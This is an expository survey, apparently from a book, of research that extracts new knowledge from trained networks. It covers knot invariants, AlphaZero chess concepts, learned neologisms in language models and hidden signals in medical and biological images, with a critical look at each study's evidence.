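The companion paper shows why the conjecture fails. When three strands of a knot that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full turn changes the slope by about −9 but twice the signature by only about −8, so the gap between them grows by about 1. With more turns, the gap grows without limit while the volume stays below a fixed bound, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ can make the conjecture true. Random knots rarely contain such long twists, so good predictions on random knots did not reveal the problem.

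The corrected theorem has an extra term:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The *injectivity radius*, inj(K), is the largest radius that a ball around every point outside the tube can have without overlapping itself. Long twists create very short loops in the space, which make this radius small and so allow a larger gap. The injectivity radius had also scored fairly high in the attribution results. A c of about 0.234 was enough for all the knots the researchers tried, and they conjecture that 0.3 is enough for every knot.

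The proof, which does not depend on the network, explains why half the slope appears in the theorem. The mathematicians constructed a surface with the knot as its edge, chosen so that the edge winds around the tube n times, where n is the even number closest to the slope. By a 1978 theorem of Gordon and Litherland, the signature equals n/2 plus a correction. The correction can only be large if the surface is complicated, and the volume and injectivity radius limit how complicated it has to be.

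| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Suspecting a connection and choosing the invariants | People |
| Calculating invariants for 2.7 million knots | Conventional software |
| Showing that the geometry predicts the signature | Network |
| Picking out three inputs | Attribution method |
| Combining them into the slope | People |
| Checking the slope against the signature | Linear model |
| Stating the first conjecture and refuting it | People, with conventional software |
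| Adding the injectivity radius | People, with a hint from the attribution method |
| Proving the theorem | People |

### Did they need a neural network?

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divided the work into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning. The only result of those two steps was that three numbers largely predict the signature. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued that conventional statistics would probably have shown this too. Neural networks do best with data like images, which have a huge number of inputs and no simple formula connecting them to the answer. The knot problem had about a dozen inputs, only three of which mattered, and a short formula.

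Davis also objected to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. People grasp a result intuitively when it makes sense to them, and learning that three inputs predict the signature 78% of the time doesn't give them that. The network's results helped the mathematicians decide where to look, but they reached any deeper understanding by themselves.

The companion paper gives Davis some support. In its initial scatter plots of several invariants, the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and a, the sideways part of the meridian. The paper also credits machine learning with revealing this relationship, so the order of events is unclear. Either way, someone could have seen it by plotting the signature against each geometric invariant. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in string theory where logistic regression,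 a simpler and standard statistical method, led physicists to a new conjecture that they then proved.

Davies and colleagues had conceded that traditional methods can find simple relationships. They were also surprised that mathematicians had overlooked this one in such a well-studied area. That oversight is a good reason to search data across different branches of mathematics, but it doesn't show that the search required a neural network.

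The paper's other main result is better evidence that the network was useful, as Davis accepted. It concerns a 40-year-old conjecture about pairs of permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Each pair has a graph and a polynomial, and the conjecture is that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Some of the graphs have more than 360,000 nodes. The attribution method showed that one kind of edge was unusually common in the parts of the graphs that most affected the network's predictions. The mathematicians hadn't expected this pattern, which a scatter plot could hardly have revealed, and it led them to a way of splitting the graph from which they could calculate the polynomial.

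Geordie Williamson, who worked on this second result, later argued in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might be. Davis accepted something close to this, and the two disagree mainly about whether to call it intuition.

### Searching for the formula automatically

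In 2024, another group repeated the knot experiment with a *Kolmogorov-Arnold network*, or KAN. Training a KAN adjusts a curve on each connection, whereas training an ordinary network adjusts weights and leaves each neuron's function fixed. Researchers can plot these curves to see how an input affects the result. *KAN* (2024) reports that a network with about 200 parameters (adjustable numbers) predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy, while DeepMind's network had about 300,000 and reached 78%. The researchers could identify the same three important inputs from the plots, without a separate attribution method.

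Researchers at Georgia Tech soon reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so the smaller size wasn't due to the new design. This supports Davis's view that the problem was too simple to need a large network.

The KAN researchers also tried to find the formula automatically. A program replaced each curve with the most similar standard function, such as a square or a sine, and combined the results. This is a form of *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula without fixing its general shape in advance. Other programs start with random formulas, alter and recombine them, and keep the best. A long formula can fit almost any data, so *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) produces a list of formulas, each the most accurate for its complexity, for the user to choose from.

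| Formula for the signature | How the researchers got it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λa / (a² + b²) | People, after DeepMind's attribution results | 83.1% |
| A short sum of standard functions | Smallest KAN | 62.6% |
| A long formula with nested sines, tangents and exponentials | Larger KAN | 84.0% |
| 4.76λa / (3.09b + 6.05a² + 3.54b²) | KAN, assuming a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| A ratio that uses only λ and a | Two KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% |

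The slope scores 83.1% here but 78% in the original study, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

A program that ranked formulas only by accuracy would have chosen the long formula over the slope, but the long formula would have been useless for the proof. The mathematicians could construct a surface from the slope because it has a geometric meaning. The fourth formula in the table looks much like the slope, and a mathematician might have recognised a² + b² as the squared length of the meridian. But the researchers already knew the slope formula when they set the program to assume a ratio.

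A symbolic regression search that prefers short formulas could plausibly have found the slope in 2021 without this help, at least once someone had supplied the right three inputs, because the formula combines them in only five operations. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) makes a similar comparison with Kepler, who found his third law of planetary motion by geometrical intuition instead of searching through formulas.

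Choosing the target was harder to automate. In another experiment, the KAN researchers trained 200 networks to distinguish real knots from shuffled data, without specifying which invariant to predict. They hoped to find any relationship among 18 invariants, but found only the one involving the signature and two other relationships, all of which mathematicians already knew.

Automated searches also depend on people to choose suitable data. *Shortcut learning in geometric knot classification* (2026) discusses networks that tell knots apart with more than 99% accuracy using measurements that change when the string moves. Such a network may have learned how the strings in its data happened to be positioned. Davies and colleagues avoided this by using only invariants, but their first conjecture was still wrong about knots unlike those in their main datasets.

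### Agents that run the whole loop

By 2026, language models could attempt every step. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that starts from a broad question, generates data, trains small models and interprets them. It then proposes conjectures, looks for counterexamples and tries to write proofs. They applied it to five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics, and it produced new results on four.

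The researchers also tested whether looking inside a network helps. They gave two agents the same predictions from a trained model, but showed only one of them what happened when they patched the model's attention heads. Each agent then wrote a mathematical rule, which was tested on 249 new pairs of examples. The rule from the agent that saw only predictions was right on both examples in 174 pairs, while the rule from the agent that also saw the patching results was right on both in 214. Because there was only one agent in each condition, chance may explain some of the gap. Still, this is direct evidence that a network's internals can contain mathematical insight that is hard to get from its predictions, and that an agent can extract it.

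The agent needed a person's help at one decisive point. It was studying whole numbers that count certain geometric arrangements, and a test meant to detect when such a number is zero by checking only some of the dimensions involved. The agent kept finding zeros that the test could detect only by checking more dimensions, first five, then six, then seven. The researchers recognised that these examples pointed to a general theorem, much as Lackenby recognised a geometric quantity in three numbers, and told the agent to look for a construction that works for every size. The agent then proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough. A better agent might recognise such a pattern without being told.

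Other projects divide the work between people and AI differently. In *KnottedGraph* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed formulas for invariants of knotted graphs, which can branch as well as form loops. The researchers fixed each formula before testing it on further cases, some far larger than those used to find it. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) uses an agent to review conjectures and score them from 1 to 3 on how interesting and ambitious they are. This automates the kind of judgement that led mathematicians to study the signature, but the scores are useful only if they match what mathematicians find valuable. In the *TASTE* experiment, models were still poor at predicting which AI safety proposals experts would prefer.

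### Proofs that nobody has read

AI systems have also taken over much of the proving. OpenAI settled the conjecture about permutations and graphs in 2026, after Zeng and colleagues' agent had proved restrictions on how the conjecture could fail. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how prime numbers are distributed.

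A person still mattered in that last proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. But Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

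AI proofs can be short. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about graphs that had been open for more than 50 years. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the mathematician Noga Alon found the proof surprisingly short.

The knot theorem gave mathematicians a quantity they could use elsewhere. They used the slope to get what seems to be the first information from hyperbolic geometry about the surfaces bounded by knots in four dimensions. Most mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they had hoped that a proof would also bring new ideas. Williams expects them to spend the next few months studying the Lean proof for insights. This is similar to reading a trained network, although every line of Lean, unlike a weight, has an exact meaning. As with SHA-256, someone could follow each step and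 still have no shorter account of the whole. Agents may help find one, if it exists.

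## Chess concepts taken from AlphaZero

The network in the knot study predicted a number that mathematicians could already calculate, but a program that plays a game better than any person may have learned ideas that nobody has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas in DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

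AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and replies, and picks the most promising one.

Schut and colleagues write H for the concepts, knowledge and abilities that people have, and M for those of the machine. The two sets overlap, since AlphaZero and human players both value a queen above a pawn. The researchers wanted to find the part of M outside H, which they write as M − H. Their main example is move 37 by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game.

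A program can also win by calculating more moves than a person could, which requires no new ideas. M − H therefore includes only new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Chess is a good place to look for M − H because centuries of games and books show fairly clearly what H contains.

### Concepts that people already had

Several of the same researchers had first looked for the overlap between H and M. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas for estimating a known concept from a layer's activations. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 others, such as whether a player is in check. The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part, from the trained network, but usually did badly on the same network before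 training, when its weights were random. The network had therefore learned something that made the concepts easier to read from its activations.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who took part in the study, compared successive versions of AlphaZero by reading their games, before he had seen the study's other results. He noticed that the earliest version misjudged the value of the pieces, and that later versions improved mostly at judging attacks on the king. Automated measurements of the network independently showed a similar order of improvement.

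But most of the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues also used an automated method to split the activations into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) similarly found that concepts such as control of the centre could be read from another chess network with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones.

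Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien" representations, a word Olah had used for the concepts of very capable networks. The deeper layers may instead be discarding information that is no longer needed to choose a move. A failed probe shows that a known concept is hard to read in that layer, but it doesn't show that an unknown concept has replaced it.

A program's play can also be unusual without reflecting knowledge that people lack. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its replies in a popular opening. Two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and the other two gave more than 85% to another, which many players today consider equally good. Someone who studied only one run might have mistaken its usual reply for new chess knowledge.

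### Searching for a direction

Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. To find new concepts, they searched AlphaZero's games for positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They expected these positions to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, a program compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. If an idea motivated the choice, some direction v should score the chosen line higher at every step. The program looked for the sparsest such direction:

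minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and of a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. The scores must also differ by some margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy every condition.

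Suppose a layer has three neurons and the margin is 1:

| Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, first move | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rejected line, first move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chosen line, second move | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected line, second move | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1's activation is higher in the chosen line both times. Neuron 2's is higher once and lower once, and neuron 3 makes no difference at first. The best solution uses only neuron 1, with a weight of 0.5.

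For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the program reversed the inequality. It excluded pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. It also added rejected lines that branched off later in the plan, so fewer directions fit by chance.

### Two filters

One of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons, so even several lines of play leave a lot of freedom in choosing the direction v. Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two automatic filters to remove them.

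The first filter tested whether a direction could be taught. A program collected other positions in which the same direction scored AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. It trained on some of the positions, with the final version as its teacher, and was tested on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

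As a control, the researchers trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. But the student trained on the concept's positions also did better when tested on random positions, so some of its advantage may have come from training on more instructive positions, whether or not they shared a single idea.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They then used a limited number of patterns from each set to reconstruct each direction. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns for every number of patterns tried. This removed 27.1% of the directions that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter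 and 17 would pass both.

This is a reasonable way to measure novelty without asking anyone, but it covers only what people play. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching the grandmasters

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

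| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The missing puzzle makes little difference.

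All four improved, but 11 more correct answers is a small number to draw conclusions from. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (roughly, how much the average would vary by chance) of 0.12. That error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may still be real, but it is much less certain than they report.

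The puzzles also changed between the first and last phases. The researchers assigned them at random, but with only four puzzles per concept, one set could easily have been harder by chance.

A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group that attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to this kind of puzzle, or because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. The researchers could have used the same control as they did for the student network, by having some players study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before everyone took the same test.

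### Putting a bishop on e3

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster suggested 9.Be3, moving a bishop to the square e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead, then retreated the bishop to e3 after Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6.

White has now used two moves to get the bishop to e3, but Black has also used an extra move to advance the pawn. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's suggestion, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

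That pawn matters four moves later, when AlphaZero's line gives up the white queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count of piece values, White trades 9 points for 6, but the advanced pawn has weakened the protection around Black's king. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with the pawn on h6 and is lost without it.

Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen. The surprising idea is to provoke a weakness in preparation for a queen sacrifice, and then to develop pieces instead of attacking at once.

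Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and, five moves later, offers a pawn next to its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and later called the pawn advance "not natural". The same player solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then two of the four new ones.

Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of this concept have in common. They describe it as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces, but that could describe many good moves.

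They also looked for links between the new direction and named concepts. The strongest hints were of links to *space* (how much of the board a player controls) and *recapture*. Both could plausibly be part of AlphaZero's plan, but nobody could reconstruct the plan from them.

An automatic search grouped the positions, and the grandmasters never saw a label for any group, so if they learned anything, they learned it from examples. They commented on individual puzzles, but the study ended without an agreed statement of any concept. This makes it hard to tell whether a player had learned the concept itself or a useful habit that covers some of the same positions.

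### When the teaching failed

The 2023 version of the study also discusses a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The key moves in the concept's two example positions are 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both advance a pawn, but on opposite sides of the board and at very different stages of the game, so it is hard to tell from the moves alone what connects them.

This concept had passed the teaching filter, which shows that a network could learn it from examples but not that a person could. The student network went through its training positions dozens of times, whereas the grandmaster saw four solutions and had limited time. The concept might also suit the way networks represent positions but seem arbitrary to people.

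A single failure is weak evidence that a concept can't be taught. Suppose teaching always works and doubles a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before teaching and four after, the player's score would fail to rise about 34% of the time. In the study, scores failed to rise on five of 13 concepts, or 38%. So the results are compatible with every concept being learnable.

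### What players learned from Go programs

Go players had been learning from programs for years without looking inside them. Daniel Filan described this around the end of 2020, in a review of evhub's post about Olah's views. By then, anyone could use programs stronger than AlphaGo. Players had changed their minds about which corner sequences favour which side, and they reviewed their games using the programs' suggested moves and estimated chances of winning.

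Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from the programs' internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise them. He wasn't sure whether this was for lack of trying, but he thought Go should be a good setting for microscope AI if the idea was promising. He also suggested the unusually clear question of whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that has a satisfactory theory. As far as he knew, nobody had found out.

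Olah was more hopeful in the discussion of the same post. He guessed that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped people could understand them with enough effort.

The chess study is the best answer so far to Filan's doubt, though it concerns chess rather than Go. McGrath and colleagues mention research on Go that looked for concepts derived from players' written annotations, but this method can only find ideas that people have already put into words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) still described the concept behind AlphaGo's famous move as not yet understood, nine years after the move was played.

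The two games also differ less than they seem to, because the grandmasters, like the Go players, saw only moves. AlphaZero's activations contributed to the lessons only by determining which positions were grouped together. To find out how much this grouping helped, researchers could compare these puzzles with a set chosen from AlphaZero's play alone, such as positions where its move is much better than the one most grandmasters would choose. If players learned just as much from that set, there would be little reason to search the activations for teaching material.

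### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles because they had no words for what they had found. Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, John Hewitt, and Robert Geirhos have since argued that people will need to invent such words. Describing a new concept in existing words makes it sound like an old one. For example, if we say that a neuron detects "sentiment", we tend to assume that it tracks what people mean by the word. A new name would remind us that it may track something different.

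Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may be able to express any concept, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if we had to define them every time. A word is also easy to combine with other words. Chess players can discuss a complicated position quickly because they share terms like "fork", for an attack on two pieces at once.

Another objection is that machines will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this may look true while machines approach human ability, but that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen once machines become superhuman.

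Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent it. In one experiment, they had Google's model Gemma score its own answers out of five, then trained a new word on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they put "extremely" before the new word in a request, Gemma gave effusive answers, which it scored at 3.8 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and their published example is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. A person can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but that is a much smaller discovery than a new idea in chess.

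In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked a model to explain its new words. Using a newer version of Gemma, they trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, such as giving wrong answers. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. In the table, 0% means the model's usual behaviour and 100% means behaviour like that in the training examples.

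| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked well, even though the training had not included any. The exception in the third row shows that the model can learn to use a word without being able to explain it.

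When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word had a similar effect on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so the researchers call it a *machine-only synonym*.

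This is a problem for using the test to explain machine concepts to people, because an explanation passes if it changes a model's behaviour. The word "lack" passes fairly well, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it. The researchers had also chosen the seven concepts and already understood them, so these experiments did not find anything in M − H.

A new word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would have to be tested with people. Several players could study the same example positions, learn a name for what the positions have in common, and then decide separately which new positions it applies to. If their answers matched one another and AlphaZero's activations, the name would refer to something they had all learned. They might manage this even if none of them could define the name, just as people can recognise a style of painting that they can't describe.

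## Signals in medical and biological data that people had not seen

Nobody has an independent record of what AlphaZero learned, so the chess study could only compare the grandmasters' moves with the program's. Medical and biological images are easier to study because a laboratory test or a patient's record can supply the right answer even if no expert can get it from the image. When a network succeeds where experts fail, researchers can describe the signal they think it used and measure how much of its accuracy they can reproduce from that description.

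### The neurotransmitter at a synapse

Neurons pass signals at synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that acts on the next. Researchers have used electron microscopes to map the connections in a whole fruit fly brain, but people can't reliably tell from the images which neurotransmitter a synapse uses. Laboratory methods can identify it, though they may take weeks for each type of cell.

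In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network on images of synapses from fly neurons with known transmitters. The network receives a cube of image data 640 nanometres wide and predicts which of six transmitters the synapse releases. It was right for 87% of synapses in neurons it hadn't trained on. Biologists expect a neuron to release only one of the six, so the researchers also assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted most often across its synapses. This was right for 94% of neurons.

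If the errors were independent, a vote among more than 30 synapses would almost never be wrong, so the errors must cluster in particular neurons. When the network's confidence was low for one neuron, it also tended to be low for the matching neuron in the other half of the brain. This suggests that the cause is something unusual about those neurons, such as a transmitter outside the six, rather than a poor image.

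The network could have been recognising the part of the brain instead of the transmitter. To check, the researchers trained it on some brain regions and tested it on others, then did the same with neurons of different developmental origins. Accuracy stayed high in both tests.

They then tried to find out what the network had noticed. Heat maps (another name for saliency maps, some of which had hardly changed on random weights) marked areas that were too large and variable to interpret. The researchers got further with *altered images*:

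1. A second network redraws a real image of, for example, a GABA synapse so that it looks like an acetylcholine synapse. It keeps irrelevant details, such as the angle of the synapse.
2. A program keeps the pair only if the original classifier labels the real image GABA and the redrawn one acetylcholine.
3. The program then looks for the smallest region responsible for the change of label.
4. People compare the two images and describe the difference.

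For the third step, the program builds a hybrid of the two images:

hybrid = m · real + (1 − m) · altered

Here m is 1 for pixels from the real image and 0 for the rest. The program searches for the smallest region of real pixels that makes the classifier give the hybrid the real image's label. This is like patching, but it replaces part of the input instead of an activation.

Pairs of images help because everything irrelevant stays the same. Some vesicles, the bubbles that hold the transmitter, changed in diameter by less than a pixel, which nobody would notice between two unrelated images. People found at least one difference for each of the 15 possible pairs of transmitters. They counted a difference only if it appeared in both directions, so if turning GABA into acetylcholine brightened a structure, the reverse had to darken it.

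The second network might still have invented these differences, since it drew half of the images. The researchers therefore checked the three most common transmitters on 222 real images. People who did not know which transmitter the classifier had predicted outlined the structures, and their measurements confirmed the following:

| Structure | Difference in real images |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two neurons | Brighter for acetylcholine than for GABA or glutamate |
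| Vesicles | Larger for glutamate than for GABA |
| T-bar, a T-shaped structure where vesicles gather | Darker for glutamate than for acetylcholine |

These are differences between averages, so we can't tell from them how often someone could identify a single synapse. The vesicle result is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers measured more than 4,000 vesicles from about 220 synapses and treated them as independent, although vesicles in the same synapse may resemble one another. For the 12 pairs that involve serotonin, dopamine or octopamine, the altered images are still the only evidence for the descriptions.

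### A patient's sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues showed that a network trained on about 1.8 million retinal photographs could, with an *AUC* of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen man's retina a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

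Poplin's heat maps often highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not whether it used their size, shape or colour.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), used such pictures only as a source of hypotheses. Their own network, trained on a much smaller collection, reached an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then studied its heat maps, along with retinal images that a program had altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The male versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a more prominent optic disc.

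From these observations, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses about measurable features. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those also held up on another 400. In men, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The second round of testing was needed because researchers who keep the largest effects from a small sample usually keep some that are large by chance. The number of branches differed between men and women by 1.07 standard deviations in the 100 photographs but by only 0.27 in the 400 (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary). Four of the nine effects disappeared altogether.

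Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images. Everyone had to pick the man's photograph from each of a series of pairs. Both groups scored about 52% at first. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, which included 50 practice pairs with answers, both scored about 66%.

Because the test used pairs, we can compare these scores directly with an AUC. People did about as well as the network the researchers had studied, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned all they could from it. But Poplin's network would get about 97% of such pairs right. Guessing would get 50%, and people improved on that by roughly 16 percentage points, about a third of the 47-point gap.

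Even this third may not come entirely from the named features. Of the five, the number of branching points separated men from women best, by 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, choosing by this feature alone would identify the man's retina in about 58% of pairs. Using five independent features, with differences as large as those found in the 400 photographs, would raise this to about 65%. The real figure is probably lower because the features overlap: a retina with more branches also has more branching points. People may also have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test images may have been easier. Including a group that practised without hearing the descriptions would have shown how much the descriptions helped.

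Yamashita and colleagues had earlier done better without looking inside a network. They measured about 40 features that clinicians already knew how to describe, and a combination of them classified photographs with 77.9% accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that testing so many features on the same data can produce false positives, and that the network may not use those features. Both objections are fair, but the result suggests that the heat maps led people to only a small part of what they could have described. The network still contributed, because its success gave people a reason to look for these features.

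Some of the remaining signal may lie near the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 but did worse on eyes with a diseased fovea. Delavari's one measurement of the fovea itself, the size of its vessel-free zone, failed the second round of testing. A later study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive.

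### Eyeliner and missing patients

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, used altered images to study eight medical prediction tasks. After training each classifier, they trained an image generator to redraw the images without changing the classifier's predictions, so that the generator would learn to draw whatever the classifier responded to. A program then adjusted the generator's settings one at a time and kept those that changed the prediction most. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists described each change in the resulting images and discussed why it might help the classifier.

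One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Some of the changes to the photographs that made this prediction more likely made sense medically, such as fainter blood vessels. But adding eyeliner had the same effect. The panel attributed this to anaemia being common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner.

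Another classifier, which predicted high blood sugar, treated a thicker pale ring around the cornea as a sign of *lower* blood sugar. This was puzzling because the ring becomes more common with age, and blood sugar also tends to rise. The panel suspected that the selection of patients explained the result. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

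In both cases, the program found the visible change and people explained it using knowledge from outside the images, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. These explanations are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method can't establish causes. The method also found possible medical signs, such as paler eyelid edges in people with high blood sugar, which may reflect a gland disease more common in people with diabetes.

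In retinal images, the method found that more visible vessels in the layer behind the retina made the classifier more likely to predict "male". Earlier research had suggested the opposite, so the panel wondered whether the men and women in this dataset differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. Describing the feature in words did not settle whether the sexes differ this way in general.

### Recorded race from X-rays

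Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that neural networks can, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays. Race here is self-reported, and the researchers treat it as a social category. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them, which makes the result harder to explain.

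They tested whether the networks might be relying on something that merely correlates with race, by giving simpler models only that information:

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

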